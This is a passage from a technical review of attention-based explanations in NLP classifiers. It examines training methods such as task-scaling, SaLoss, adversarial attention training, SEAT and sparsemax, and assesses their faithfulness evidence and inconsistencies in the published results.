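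The measured fragility also depends on the length of the text. If one word has an output score of 6 and all the others score 0, uniform attention over a 17-word text gives an average score of 0.35 and a 59% probability of "positive". In a 234-word text, the average length of an IMDB review in this study, the average score falls to 0.03 and the probability to 51%. Tutek and Šnajder acknowledge that longer texts are naturally more fragile. This complicates comparisons between datasets, but not between training methods on the same dataset.

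F1 can also exaggerate the effect. With dot-product attention and tying on the anemia task, uniform weights reduced F1 from 91.0 to zero, meaning the model identified no positive cases. When most hidden states have output scores near zero, uniform attention leaves the predicted probability for every text close to 50%, and a slight bias can put them all in the same class. Tutek therefore added the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the correct label (0 or 1). Averaged over datasets and models, the regularisers lowered the F1 of models with altered attention by 0.14 and raised their Brier score by 0.07, so the effect is also present in the probabilities.

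Shuffling the attention weights hurts deeper models less. On IMDB, it lowered the ordinary model's F1 by 13.4 points with one LSTM layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. With tying, the drop was still more than 21 points with three layers, about half the drop with one. These results, which Tutek and Šnajder describe as preliminary, suggest that the problem is harder to fix in deeper models.

### Scoring each word without its context

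Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, left the hidden states as they were and multiplied each one by an extra score, s, for the word at its position:

h_α = Σ_t α_t s(x_t) h_t

The score depends only on the word x_t, so "horrible" has the same score in every text. This method, called task-scaling, is based on bag-of-words models, which give each word a single weight. The simplest version, Lin-TaSc, learns one number u for each word and multiplies it by the sum of the entries in the word's embedding. Feat-TaSc learns a separate number for each entry of the embedding, and Conv-TaSc passes the scaled embedding through a small convolutional network. All three are trained with the ordinary task loss.

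Chrysostomou and Aletras tested the TaSc variants with five encoders on five datasets by deleting words from the text, a stricter test than erasing attention weights. Like Serrano and Smith, they ranked words by attention weight, by the gradient with respect to that weight, and by the product of the two. The table gives averages for Lin-TaSc with additive attention.

| Ranking | Labels changed by deleting the top word, ordinary | Same, task-scaled | Share of words deleted before the label changes, ordinary | Same, task-scaled |
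|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 8.4% | 7.3% | 44% | 39% |
| Gradient | 8.2% | 10.2% | 36% | 21% |
| Weight × gradient | 11.7% | 14.0% | 32% | 17% |

The rankings that use gradients improved on both tests. In all three versions of task-scaling, the plain attention weight became slightly worse at identifying the single most important word.

The difference arises because the gradient includes the new word score, while the attention weight does not. Position t now contributes α_t s(x_t)(θ·h_t) to the output score, so the derivative of the output score with respect to α_t is s(x_t)(θ·h_t). If two words have attention weights of 0.5 and 0.3 and word scores of 0.2 and 2, the model multiplies their hidden states by 0.1 and 0.6, but a heatmap of attention weights would put them in the wrong order. The word score can also be negative, which reverses the direction of a word's effect. Task-scaling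 may improve explanations that use attention, but it gives readers less reason to trust an ordinary heatmap.

The gains were largest in models that combine information across words. With the combined ranking, the share of words deleted before the label changed fell from 43% to 16% for a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, and from 52% to 29% for BERT, but only from 17% to 15% for an encoder that processes each word without context. On the anemia summaries, the average number of words deleted fell from 220 to 44. F1 stayed about the same or rose in most models, though BERT lost about two points on SST.

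### Better explanations or different models?

Mohankumar and colleagues trained hidden states to differ, which makes their weighted sum more likely to change when the attention weights are shuffled. Tutek and Šnajder trained hidden states to resemble their embeddings, then measured how much information the two shared. Success on these tests shows that training achieved its immediate aim. Chrysostomou and Aletras gave each word a more direct effect on the output and then measured the effect of deleting words, although they did not optimise these erasure scores themselves.

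An erasure test can fairly compare two word rankings within one model, because deleting the same words has the same effect whichever ranking is being tested. Comparing scores from two models is harder. One model may change its answer sooner because its ranking is better, or because it is more sensitive to deletions in general.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, greatly increased attention's comprehensiveness score without changing a model's predictions or heatmaps for full texts. They trained a BERT classifier to recognise whether an input was a full text, the highlighted words alone or the text without them, and added it to an existing model. The combined system normally returned the original prediction for full texts, but set the predicted label's probability to zero when it detected that the highlighted words were missing.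 On a set of film reviews, this raised attention's comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89. Even randomly chosen words scored 0.65 after the change, well above attention's original score.

None of the three training methods does this deliberately, but all produce new models that may handle incomplete texts differently. Chrysostomou and Aletras found that task-scaling usually improved the erasure scores of word omission and Integrated Gradients too, which suggests that labels became easier to change in general. That possibility also weakens one of their main comparisons. They report that weight × gradient in task-scaled models needed fewer deletions than three standard attribution methods in 40 of 50 cases, but they applied the standard methods to ordinary models.

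Deleting words in random order from both models' inputs is a useful check. If this also changes the label sooner in the new model, at least part of the gain comes from that model being more sensitive to deletion, rather than from its attention weights. Mohankumar and colleagues included a random ordering for each model when they removed hidden states, which makes their result more convincing.

A model that is easier to change may still be easier to explain, because if it really relies on 44 words instead of 220, a shorter explanation can be accurate. A developer who deploys the new model gets this benefit, but the new model's heatmaps are not evidence about an ordinary model already in use.

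### Transformers and later work

Both Mohankumar et al. and Tutek and Šnajder tested their methods only on recurrent encoders. Chrysostomou and Aletras included BERT, but they placed a separate attention layer on top of it and left BERT's own attention heads for future work. Even with task-scaling, BERT needed more deletions than any other encoder, and Conv-TaSc did not help it on the combined ranking.

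BERT already uses two of Tutek and Šnajder's remedies, residual connections and masked-word prediction. Yet Brunner and colleagues found that most of the content of each hidden state in BERT's last layer comes from other words, so these remedies do not keep context out of a deep transformer's hidden states. A tying penalty might, but it would also remove much of the context that makes BERT accurate.

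Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Enjoy the Salience*, did train the attention heads of BERT and two similar transformers. Their method, SaLoss, uses TextRank, an algorithm that scores words by their connections to nearby words in a text. It adds this penalty to the task loss:

λ Σ_t α_t (log α_t − log σ_t)

Here σ_t is the normalised TextRank score of word t, and α_t is the classification token's attention to that word in the last layer, averaged over heads. The value of λ, chosen separately for each dataset, was only 0.0001 or 0.001.

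When words were ranked by attention, the share that had to be deleted to change the predicted label fell from 55% to 42% on SST and from 40% to 19% on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset. On AG News it rose from 43% to 53%. This was the only one of 20 combinations of dataset and ranking method that did not improve. Integrated Gradients also improved on all five datasets, although the penalty applied only to attention, so the models' predictions had probably become easier to change. TextRank uses neither the label nor information about what the model relies on, so attention that follows it becomes faithful only if the model also learns to rely on the same words.

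Chrysostomou and Aletras also trained new classifiers on only the words that received the most attention. F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.87 on SST and from 0.48 to 0.53 on a set of tweets, with no significant gain on the other three datasets. Like Wiegreffe and Pinter's diagnostic, this result shows that the selected words are useful for the task, but not that the first model relied on them.

Some recent work changes how researchers interpret attention instead of retraining the model. *Contribution Weights* (2026) proposes a measure that uses both the attention weights and the length and direction of the vectors they multiply. When the researchers removed tokens from mathematics problems and other texts, this measure predicted the effect better than raw attention for every model and dataset they tested.

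*Learning to Explain* (2026) trains a small network, ExpNet, to convert 24 attention features for each token in BERT into a single importance score. ExpNet is trained to predict whether people marked the word as a reason for the label, so it learns to produce plausible explanations, which may not be faithful. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) warns against a similar confusion. ExpNet also trains only on texts that BERT classified correctly, so it sees no examples of what BERT attends to when BERT is wrong.

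## Can training make attention weights stable, and are stable weights more faithful?

Mohankumar and colleagues, and Tutek and Šnajder, trained classifiers whose predictions depend more on the attention weights. Other researchers have done nearly the opposite, training models to give the same answer when the attention is disturbed and arguing that people cannot trust an explanation that changes with slight noise. These methods seem to make predictions steadier. It is much less clear that they make the weights steadier, and steady weights can still point to the wrong words.

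### Training on the worst-case attention scores

Adversarial training finds the small disturbance to each training example that would hurt the model most, then trains the model to get the disturbed example right as well. Researchers first used it on images and later on word embeddings. Kitada and Iyatomi (2020), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, applied it to the attention scores of Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM models. If e is the list of scores for a text before the softmax, the worst disturbance r of length at most ε is

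r = argmax L(e + r, y) over ‖r‖ ≤ ε, approximately ε g/‖g‖, where g = ∂L/∂e

An exact search would be slow, so they take a single step along the gradient. The new training loss is L(e, y) + λL(e + r, y), with λ set to 1.

In the earlier example, the words in "dull little film" have equal attention weights and output scores of −3, 0 and 0, and the label is "negative". The gradient is −0.18 for "dull" and 0.09 for each of the other words. With ε = 1, the disturbance is −0.82 for "dull" and 0.41 for each of the others. It cuts the weight on "dull" from 0.33 to 0.13 and raises the predicted probability of "positive" from 27% to about 40%.

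Training can reduce this extra loss by widening the gap between the score of "dull" and the other scores, so that a disturbance of length ε has little effect. This makes the heatmap sharper. Training can also change the hidden states so that "little" and "film" indicate "negative" too, which makes the heatmap irrelevant to the prediction. Kitada and Iyatomi observed that their trained models tended to focus strongly on a few words, which suggests that training widened the gap between scores.

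The table gives each model's score in percent (F1 for the first four datasets, accuracy for the two question-answering tasks, micro-F1 for SNLI), with the Pearson correlation between attention weights and gradients in brackets. For comparison, Kitada and Iyatomi also trained models with random noise in the attention. The last column shows results for Attention iAT, a variant of their method.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Random noise | Worst case | Worst case, iAT |
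|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 79.27 (0.652) | 81.90 (0.531) | 81.72 (0.852) | 82.20 (0.876) |
| IMDB | 88.77 (0.788) | 89.79 (0.628) | 90.00 (0.819) | 90.21 (0.861) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 95.05 (0.891) | 96.09 (0.883) | 96.69 (0.868) | 96.58 (0.897) |
| AG News | 95.27 (0.822) | 96.08 (0.792) | 96.12 (0.835) | 96.19 (0.891) |
| CNN | 64.95 (0.765) | 65.78 (0.614) | 65.93 (0.771) | 66.17 (0.784) |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 45.10 (0.459) | 80.60 (0.584) | 82.30 (0.632) | 85.40 (0.710) |
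| SNLI | 78.64 (0.764) | 79.23 (0.569) | 79.19 (0.792) | 79.32 (0.818) |

Training with random noise made the models more robust to disturbed attention and produced most of the gain in accuracy. But on eight of the study's ten datasets, it lowered the correlation between attention weights and gradients, another measure of importance. Kitada and Iyatomi suspect this is because the noise smooths the gradients around each training example.

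The worst-case disturbance raised the correlation on nine of the ten datasets, perhaps partly because the attention was sharper. When nearly all the weight is on one position, the output depends on the text almost entirely through that position's hidden state, so the gradient tends to peak at the same word. If this explains part of the rise, the model relies more on that word, and training has changed the model as well as its heatmap.

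The iAT variant builds the disturbance for word t from the differences between its score and every other word's score. Let d̃_t be the list of those differences, scaled to length 1. The disturbance is r_t = a_t·d̃_t, and the method looks for the coefficients a_t that increase the loss most. If g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to r_t, the gradient with respect to a_t is g_t d̃_t, so a single step from zero gives a_t = ε g_t d̃_t/‖g‖. Since d̃_t·d̃_t = 1, the disturbance is r_t = ε g_t/‖g‖, exactly as in the plain method. The formulas therefore don't support Kitada and Iyatomi's explanation that the variant does better because it magnifies small differences in attention. Its gains, which are mostly small, may come from implementation details or chance.

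They also varied the size of the disturbance, ε, between 0 and 30 and found that performance hardly changed, whereas adversarial training on word embeddings performed worse as ε grew. They interpreted this as robustness, but it could also be a property of the softmax, because once a disturbance has moved nearly all the weight to the most harmful position, a larger one can change the weights only slightly more.

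None of these experiments measured whether the attention weights change less between random seeds or when the text is reworded. *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023), a thesis that includes this work, extends it to virtual adversarial training. That method penalises changes in the model's prediction rather than errors against the correct label, so it can also train on unlabelled texts.

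### The three conditions of SEAT

Hu and colleagues object that adversarial training does nothing to keep the new attention close to the original, and so loses whatever the original explained. Their method, SEAT (Stable and Explainable Attention), replaces a model's ordinary weights w with new weights w̃ that must meet three conditions for every text x, where y(x, w) is the model's prediction with weights w.

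- Close predictions: D₁(y(x, w̃), y(x, w)) ≤ γ
- Similar top words: V_k(w̃, w) ≥ β, where V_k is the share of the top k words that the two sets of weights have in common
- Stability: D₂(y(x, w̃), y(x, w̃ + δ)) ≤ a for every disturbance δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ R

D₁ and D₂ measure the distance between two predictions, and γ, β, a and R are chosen limits. In the experiments, k is 7 and both distances are binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for two-way classification.

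The first condition is meant to preserve accuracy. Hu and colleagues add that w̃ equals w if γ is zero, but different sets of weights can give the same prediction, as they did in the earlier "dull little film" example.

The second condition is meant to preserve the explanation, but it depends only on which words are in the top seven, not on their order or the sizes of their weights. Any text of seven words or fewer meets it automatically. In a longer text, almost equal weights can also meet it if the right seven words rank highest, even though the resulting heatmap would be practically blank.

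### How the training works

To find such weights, Hu and colleagues turn the conditions into penalties and minimise their sum, averaged over texts:

D₁(y(x, w̃), y(x, w)) + λ₂ L_topk(w, w̃) + λ₁ max D₂(y(x, w̃), y(x, w̃ + δ)) over ‖δ‖ ≤ R

They set λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 1,000. The overlap V_k is a count, which changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a smooth substitute:

L_topk = (1/2k) (Σ_{t∈S} |w_t − w̃_t| + Σ_{t∈S̃} |w_t − w̃_t|)

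where S holds the top k positions under w and S̃ the top k under w̃.

The substitute penalises differences in the sizes of the weights as well as in which words make the top k, so it can rank two sets of weights in the opposite order from the overlap. For example, with k = 2 and ordinary weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1), new weights of (0.3, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1) have the same top two words and a loss of 0.2. New weights of (0.45, 0.2, 0.25, 0.1) share only one of the top two words but have a lower loss, about 0.09. The substitute still worked well enough in practice, and the overlap reached 93% on SST and on Rotten Tomatoes, another set of film-review sentences. By comparison, two random sets of seven words in a 19-word text, the average length in SST, would share about 37%.

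Training alternates between two steps. The first holds w̃ fixed and changes δ over several gradient steps to make the prediction move as far as possible, pulling δ back to length R whenever it grows longer. The second holds δ fixed and adjusts w̃ to lower all three penalties. (The published pseudocode subtracts the gradients of the last two penalties where the objective adds them. Anyone who followed it literally would be training for less overlap and less stability.)

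### What the stability condition constrains

The third condition, which Hu and colleagues call stability, is about insensitivity to attention. In a classifier with a linear output layer, it hardly concerns the weights at all. With s_t as the output score at position t, adding δ to the weights changes the raw output from Σ w̃_t s_t to

Σ w̃_t s_t + Σ δ_t s_t

The added term does not contain w̃, so its largest possible size does not depend on the attention weights. If ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length, that size is R‖s‖. If the words in "dull little film" have output scores of −4, −3 and −5, ‖s‖ is 7.07, so with R = 0.1 the raw output can move by up to 0.71. The weights affect how much the prediction can change only by setting the starting raw output, because the final activation function changes a confident prediction less. If the raw output starts at −4, the probability of "positive" can rise from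 1.8% to 3.6%. If all the weight is on "film", the raw output starts at −5 and the probability can rise only from 0.7% to 1.4%.

SEAT's definition leaves the hidden states and output layer unchanged, so its third condition mainly favours weights that make the prediction more confident. Using cross-entropy for D₂ adds to this effect, because a 50% prediction that no disturbance can change still has a penalty of 0.69, while an equally stable 99% prediction has a penalty of 0.06. If training also updates the rest of the model, it can lower the penalty by making the output scores smaller, which again is unrelated to how attention is distributed.

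Hu and colleagues describe the ideal case as R = ∞ and a = 0, where no disturbance of any size changes the prediction. Then Σ δ_t s_t must be zero for every possible δ, so every output score must be zero, and the model gives the same prediction for every text. If δ may only produce weights that sum to 1, the output scores within each text only need to be equal. Such a model can still classify texts, but its attention weights have no effect on the prediction. Jain and Wallace counted this lack of effect against attention as an explanation.

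The conflict mostly disappears when R is small. Suppose two words have output scores of −4 and 4 and attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so the raw output is −3.2. With R = 0.01, the output can move by only 0.06, but swapping the two weights would change it to 3.2 and reverse the label. With a small R, the condition therefore requires only that small changes in attention have small effects, and a model that depends heavily on its attention can meet it. But Hu and colleagues want R to be as large as possible, and the larger it is, the less the output can depend on the weights.

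### Noise, synonyms and seeds

Hu and colleagues tested SEAT with a recurrent network (RNN), a BiLSTM and BERT, and compared it with ordinary attention and with adversarial training on words or on attention. In the first test, they added random noise to the embedding of one word. The table gives the results on SST for noise of size 0.001. JSD measures how much the attention weights changed after the noise was added, and TVD measures how much the predictions changed.

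| Encoder | Training | JSD | TVD, as reported | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | Ordinary | 0.019 | 19.566 | 0.811 |
| RNN | Worst-case attention | 0.047 | 2.394 | 0.782 |
| RNN | SEAT | 0.00000028 | 1.099 | 0.813 |
| BiLSTM | Ordinary | 0.027 | 18.640 | 0.809 |
| BiLSTM | Worst-case attention | 0.028 | 1.661 | 0.779 |
| BiLSTM | SEAT | 0.00000002 | 0.777 | 0.802 |
| BERT | Ordinary | 0.005 | 2.605 | 0.912 |
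| BERT | Worst-case attention | 0.005 | 0.156 | 0.907 |
| BERT | SEAT | 0.00000028 | 0.036 | 0.907 |

The rows for worst-case attention are the plain version of Kitada and Iyatomi's method. They show that training can make predictions steadier without making attention steadier. Across the three encoders and four datasets, this training lowered the TVD in all 12 cases, but the attention weights changed more than ordinary ones in nine of them. SEAT's rationale is that a model which tolerates noise in its attention will also have attention that noise does not move. These results contradict that rationale for the method that trains most directly on disturbed attention.

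The second test replaces random words in texts given to BERT with the words whose vectors are closest. These are not always synonyms, because opposites such as "good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts and so also tend to have similar vectors. On SST, replacing one word gave an average JSD of 0.315 for ordinary attention and 0.00000155 for SEAT, with F1 scores of 0.912 and 0.907. Moving the large weight in (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) from the first word to the last gives a JSD of about 0.31, so the ordinary heatmaps changed drastically. SEAT's JSD corresponds to moving about 0.001 of the weight from the first word to the second.

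The third test trains RNNs with different seeds and measures the largest JSD between a base model's attention and that of the other runs. These values were closer to zero and less spread out for SEAT on SST, Rotten Tomatoes and a hate-speech dataset. In one example, the JSD between runs was 0.008 for ordinary attention and 0.0000065 for SEAT.

Accuracy held up throughout. The F1 scores are probably a little high because training stopped when the test score was best, but this applies to every method.

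The reported TVDs can at most show which method did better within a column. Hu and colleagues use the standard definition, under which no value can exceed 1, yet their figures go up to 28.5 and they give no other scale. The figures might be sums over a batch of texts, since the largest is 28.5 for the recurrent models, which used batches of 32, and 3.9 for BERT, which used batches of 8. But then a tiny perturbation of one word would change ordinary RNN predictions on SST by an average of 0.61 per text. The reported TVD also rises only from 19.6 to 20.7 when the noise is ten times larger. The values for single examples don't fit the definition either. One prediction goes from 99.9% negative to 99.9% positive, which is a TVD of 0.998 by the formula, but the reported value is 2.321.

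### Can the near-zero divergences be right?

Attention weights that ignored the text would have a JSD of exactly zero in the first two tests. SEAT's values are so close to zero that this possibility needs ruling out. Two of its values under embedding noise are slightly negative, but JSD cannot be negative, so these are rounding error around zero.

The 93% overlap with ordinary attention's top seven words is evidence against completely fixed weights, because a ranking that never changed would probably share far fewer top words with weights that respond to the text. Nearly equal weights with small differences in the right order would pass both tests, but with λ₂ at 1,000, training strongly penalises any top weight that differs in size from the ordinary one. SEAT should therefore produce nearly equal weights only where ordinary attention does too.

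SEAT's weights cannot closely follow the ordinary ones on every text and also stay stable when a synonym swap greatly changes the ordinary weights. The square root of the JSD is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. For a typical pair of texts, the swap moves the ordinary weights by 0.56 (the square root of 0.315) and SEAT's by about 0.001. SEAT's distances from ordinary attention on the original and on the reworded text must therefore add up to at least 0.56, so at least one of them must be 0.28 or more, a JSD of about 0.08. That is roughly the distance between weights of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.47, 0.43, 0.1).

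The same problem affects the seed test. If each SEAT run copies an ordinary model trained with a different seed, the runs should differ as those models do. If all runs copy the same ordinary model, their agreement shows only that the copying worked.

The published figures also have faults that make them weak evidence either way. In the synonym test, the JSD and TVD of every method except ordinary attention stay the same, to the last printed digit, whether one, two or three words are swapped. SEAT's four JSDs also reappear in the test with embedding noise of 0.05. Three swaps should change attention more than one, and certainly shouldn't change it by the same amount as embedding noise. Either the tables repeat a single set of measurements, or something other than the changes to the text produced the differences. Two tables also disagree with each other. With noise of 0.01 on SST, the JSD for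 ordinary attention in BERT is 0.004 in one and 0.140 in the other, and the JSD for SEAT in the BiLSTM is 0.00000016 in one and 0.028 in the other.

### Which penalty does the work?

Hu and colleagues also trained models with only one of the two added penalties. Despite those inconsistencies, these experiments are the most informative part of the study because they separate stability from similarity to ordinary attention. The table gives results on SST with embedding noise of 0.01.

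| Encoder | Added penalties | JSD | TVD, as reported | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | None | 0.025 | 21.464 | 5.744 | 0.0007 |
| RNN | Stability | 0.017 | 1.966 | 5.280 | 0.0006 |
| RNN | Top words | 0.00000008 | 2.997 | 5.944 | 0.0002 |
| RNN | Both | 0.00000007 | 1.275 | 6.016 | 0.0001 |
| BiLSTM | None | 0.059 | 20.398 | 5.182 | 0.255 |
| BiLSTM | Stability | 0.033 | 1.214 | 2.219 | 0.016 |
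| BiLSTM | Top words | 0.030 | 1.745 | 5.167 | 0.004 |
| BiLSTM | Both | 0.028 | 1.095 | 5.435 | 0.000004 |
| BERT | None | 0.140 | 2.617 | 0.003 | 0.310 |
| BERT | Stability | 0.114 | 0.056 | 0.002 | 0.280 |
| BERT | Top words | 0.006 | 0.157 | 0.210 | 0.090 |
| BERT | Both | 0.00000025 | 0.028 | 0.497 | 0.019 |

By itself, the stability penalty greatly reduced the change in predictions, but it did little to stabilize the attention weights in the RNN and BERT. This is expected from the algebra, because the penalty constrains the prediction. In those two models, most of the fall in JSD came from the penalty on top words. This is strange, because copying ordinary attention should not make weights more stable. In the RNN, the top-word penalty supposedly made them 300,000 times more stable than the weights they were copying.

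Hu and colleagues say in their published abstract that a slight disturbance will change neither the attention nor the prediction much, but their definition limits only the change in the prediction. In a later version, *Towards stable and explainable attention mechanisms*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) partly address this by adding a second definition, SEAT++, meant to make the explanation itself more stable under disturbance. They report that SEAT and SEAT++ are both more stable than the other methods on the same three encoders, with almost no loss of accuracy.

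Training the attention weights themselves to be stable is an improvement, because stability is a property of the weights. It also makes guarding against weights that ignore the text more important, since such weights meet any stability requirement perfectly. One safeguard is to keep the highest-weighted words close to those of ordinary attention, but this conflicts with stability wherever ordinary attention is unstable.

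### The case that SEAT is more faithful

The best evidence for SEAT comes from three measures of explanation quality. Hu and colleagues use comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a measure from Yin and colleagues, which is the smallest disturbance to the highlighted words' embeddings that changes the label. A small disturbance suggests that the explanation found words the model depends on. SEAT had the best score, or tied for it, on all three measures with every encoder and dataset in the main comparison. For BERT on SST, it raised comprehensiveness from 0.003 to 0.497 and lowered sufficiency from 0.310 to zero. Hu and colleagues conclude that making attention more stable makes it more faithful.

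The comprehensiveness scores for the recurrent models are again out of range, reaching 6.6 when the maximum is 1. The BERT scores are within range.

Even if the results are taken at face value, stability alone does not explain the gains. The stability penalty by itself lowered comprehensiveness in all three encoders, by more than half in the BiLSTM. It improved sufficiency, but only slightly in the RNN and BERT. It helped when added to the other penalty, most clearly in BERT, where comprehensiveness rose from 0.210 to 0.497.

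The jump in BERT's comprehensiveness is also suspicious because SEAT's top words are supposed to be nearly the same as those of ordinary attention. Yet deleting each model's top words from the same texts changed the ordinary model's prediction by 0.3 percentage points and the SEAT model's by 50. The few words that differ may be the decisive ones, but a simpler explanation is that SEAT's training made the model more sensitive to missing words in general. Deleting random words from both models' inputs would show which explanation is right.

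### Does stability bring faithfulness?

Hu and colleagues argue that users cannot work out a model's reasons from a heatmap that noise can change, and that an unstable explanation is a poor tool for finding a model's faults. If noise changes the heatmap but not the model's reasoning, at least one of the two heatmaps is wrong. Stability is therefore necessary for faithfulness if the model reasons in the same way about the original and noisy inputs.

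Attention weights can be stable without being faithful. Equal weights on every word are perfectly stable, but they don't identify any word as more important than the others. A model that always put its largest weight on the first word would be just as stable, but its heatmaps would be wrong whenever the answer depended on another word.

Stability is also not always desirable. When Hu and colleagues replace two words of "This film is just plain horrible" with synonyms, an ordinary model's prediction changes from 99.9% negative to 59.2% positive. Something in the model's processing clearly changed, so a faithful explanation should change too. But the JSD between the two heatmaps is only 0.012, so the attention stayed fairly stable and failed to reveal the reversal. The SEAT model stayed at 98.9% negative after the same edit, so a stable heatmap suits it better. The benefit there is a more reliable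 classifier, which would be useful even without a heatmap.

SEAT's weights have to share their top seven words with ordinary attention, so if ordinary attention ranks the wrong words highest, SEAT will rank many of the same wrong words highest. Hu and colleagues fault Kitada and Iyatomi for losing the explanatory value of ordinary attention, yet SEAT starts from the premise that ordinary attention is not a faithful explanation. These positions are consistent only if ordinary attention picks out the right words apart from some random error. Training might then remove the error, because a network that learns one rule for all texts cannot easily reproduce errors that follow no rule. But the evidence does not show that the error is only random. Much of ordinary attention's unfaithfulness comes from hidden states that mix words together and from output scores that a heatmap leaves out, and making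 the weights stable fixes neither problem.

Tutek and Šnajder count it in favour of attention when changing the weights easily changes the prediction, whereas Hu and colleagues train the prediction to stay the same when the weights change. Both call their result more interpretable. Tutek and Šnajder have the better argument about whether attention caused the model's answer, since weights that make no difference to a prediction cannot be the reason for it. Hu and colleagues are right that a heatmap should change little after a harmless edit, but training a prediction to ignore its weights does not make the weights themselves stable.

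A fair test of stable attention would include edits that should change the weights. If "horrible" moves from the end of the sentence to the beginning, the largest weight should move with it, and if a neutral word replaces "horrible", the largest weight should fall on another word. Weights that stay stable under synonym swaps but change with these edits would at least depend on the text. Erasure tests would still be needed to check whether the model relies on the words with the largest weights.

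## Does sparse attention, or attention taught from human highlights, explain better?

SEAT keeps most of the words that ordinary attention ranks highest, while other methods aim to change which words the heatmap shows. Some make attention sparse, so most words get little or no weight, and others train it to match words people have highlighted. The resulting heatmaps are often easier to read, but in small text classifiers there is little evidence that they are more faithful, because the encoder can move information to whichever positions get the weight.

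### Two ways to make attention sparse

A softmax never gives a word a weight of exactly zero, so in a long text many small weights can add up to a large share of the total. One remedy is to add the entropy of the weights to the training loss:

L = L_task + λ · (−Σ_t α_t log_T α_t)

where T is the number of words in the text. With logarithms in base T, the entropy is 1 when all the weights are equal and 0 when one word has all the weight. For weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 it is 0.58. The penalty makes small weights smaller, but the softmax still keeps them above zero.

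Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, replaced the softmax itself. Their sparsemax function returns the weights that lie closest to the raw scores e:

sparsemax(e) = argmin ‖p − e‖², over all non-negative p that sum to 1

Sparsemax subtracts the same threshold from every score and sets any negative result to zero. Suppose the words in "dull little film" have scores of 1.0, 0.6 and 0. A softmax gives them weights of 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18. Sparsemax uses a threshold of 0.3 here, which gives weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. If one word's score is at least 1 higher than all the others, sparsemax gives that word all the weight.

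Sparsemax also changes how attention learns. When a word has zero weight, a small change in its score leaves the weight at zero, so training on that text does not directly raise the score, even if the word would be useful.

On SNLI, Martins and Astudillo's classifier reached 82.20% accuracy with sparsemax and 82.08% with softmax. They called the sparse weights more interpretable based on four examples. In one, the model had to judge whether "A boy is riding an animal" follows from a longer sentence, and only "rides on" and "camel" in the longer sentence received any weight. This selection is sensible, but it shows only that the heatmap is plausible.

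### Few positions, many words

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested whether sparse weights lead a reader to a small set of influential words. They trained BiLSTMs and two-layer transformers on IMDB, SST and 20 Newsgroups, and used gradients and leave-one-out to measure the importance of both words and hidden states. The table gives the mean Kendall's τ between attention and gradient importance.

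| Model and dataset | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | Hidden states, softmax | Hidden states, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| BiLSTM, 20 Newsgroups | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| BiLSTM, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDB | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, 20 Newsgroups | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

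In the BiLSTMs, sparse attention ranks the hidden states by importance almost perfectly but ranks the words poorly. Part of the near-perfect agreement is automatic, since a hidden state with zero weight has no effect on the output. The word ranking is worse because each hidden state also contains information from other words. Meister and colleagues measured how evenly the words of a text influence each hidden state, on a scale from 0 (a single word) to 1 (all words equally). In BiLSTMs on IMDB, the score was 0.71 with a softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. For a review of average length, 0.72 is equivalent to an even spread over about 40 words, so one highlighted word in a heatmap can represent a hidden state influenced by dozens of words.

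A model that gives all its weight to the last position in every text has the sparsest attention possible. As Meister and colleagues point out, this is the same as the older kind of encoder without attention, which summarises the whole text in its final state. The heatmap would always highlight the last word, whatever the prediction depended on.

They suspect that training for sparsity encourages this kind of rearrangement. They reran the adversary experiment on IMDB. When they changed the attention of a trained BiLSTM but kept its other parameters, accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.76. When they instead trained a new model whose attention differed just as much from the original, accuracy stayed at 0.90, presumably because the new encoder had put the information in the positions that now received attention.

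Meister and colleagues also make the stronger claim that sparsity may make attention a worse guide to which words matter. They varied the degree of sparsity with sparsegen, an adjustable version of sparsemax, and on IMDB the correlation between attention and word importance fell as the weights got sparser. Their correlation measure could account for some of that fall. They used τ-b, a version of Kendall's τ that allows for ties, but τ-b cannot reach 1 when one ranking has many ties and the other has none. If attention ranked the ten most important words of a 179-word review correctly and gave the rest zero weight, τ-b would be only 0.33. This limit doesn't apply to the correlation for hidden states, because those with zero weight also tie at zero importance.

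The results comparing sparsemax with softmax are also mixed. Across both encoders, all three datasets and both measures of importance, the correlation between attention and the importance of the words fell in seven cases and rose in five. Meister and colleagues also conclude that influence spreads over more words as attention gets sparser, yet they report a negative correlation between the sparsity setting and that spread (−0.94 for the BiLSTM on IMDB). By their own definition of the setting, this means influence became more concentrated. The safer conclusion is that sparse attention did not identify a small set of influential words and should not be assumed to do so. They cite one contrary result, in which sparsity made attention more useful for explaining a model's decisions.

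### Sparse attention in every layer of a transformer

A BiLSTM mixes information from different words before the attention layer, so sparse attention weights cannot prevent the mixing. In a transformer, information moves between positions only through attention, so making every head sparse limits the mixing.

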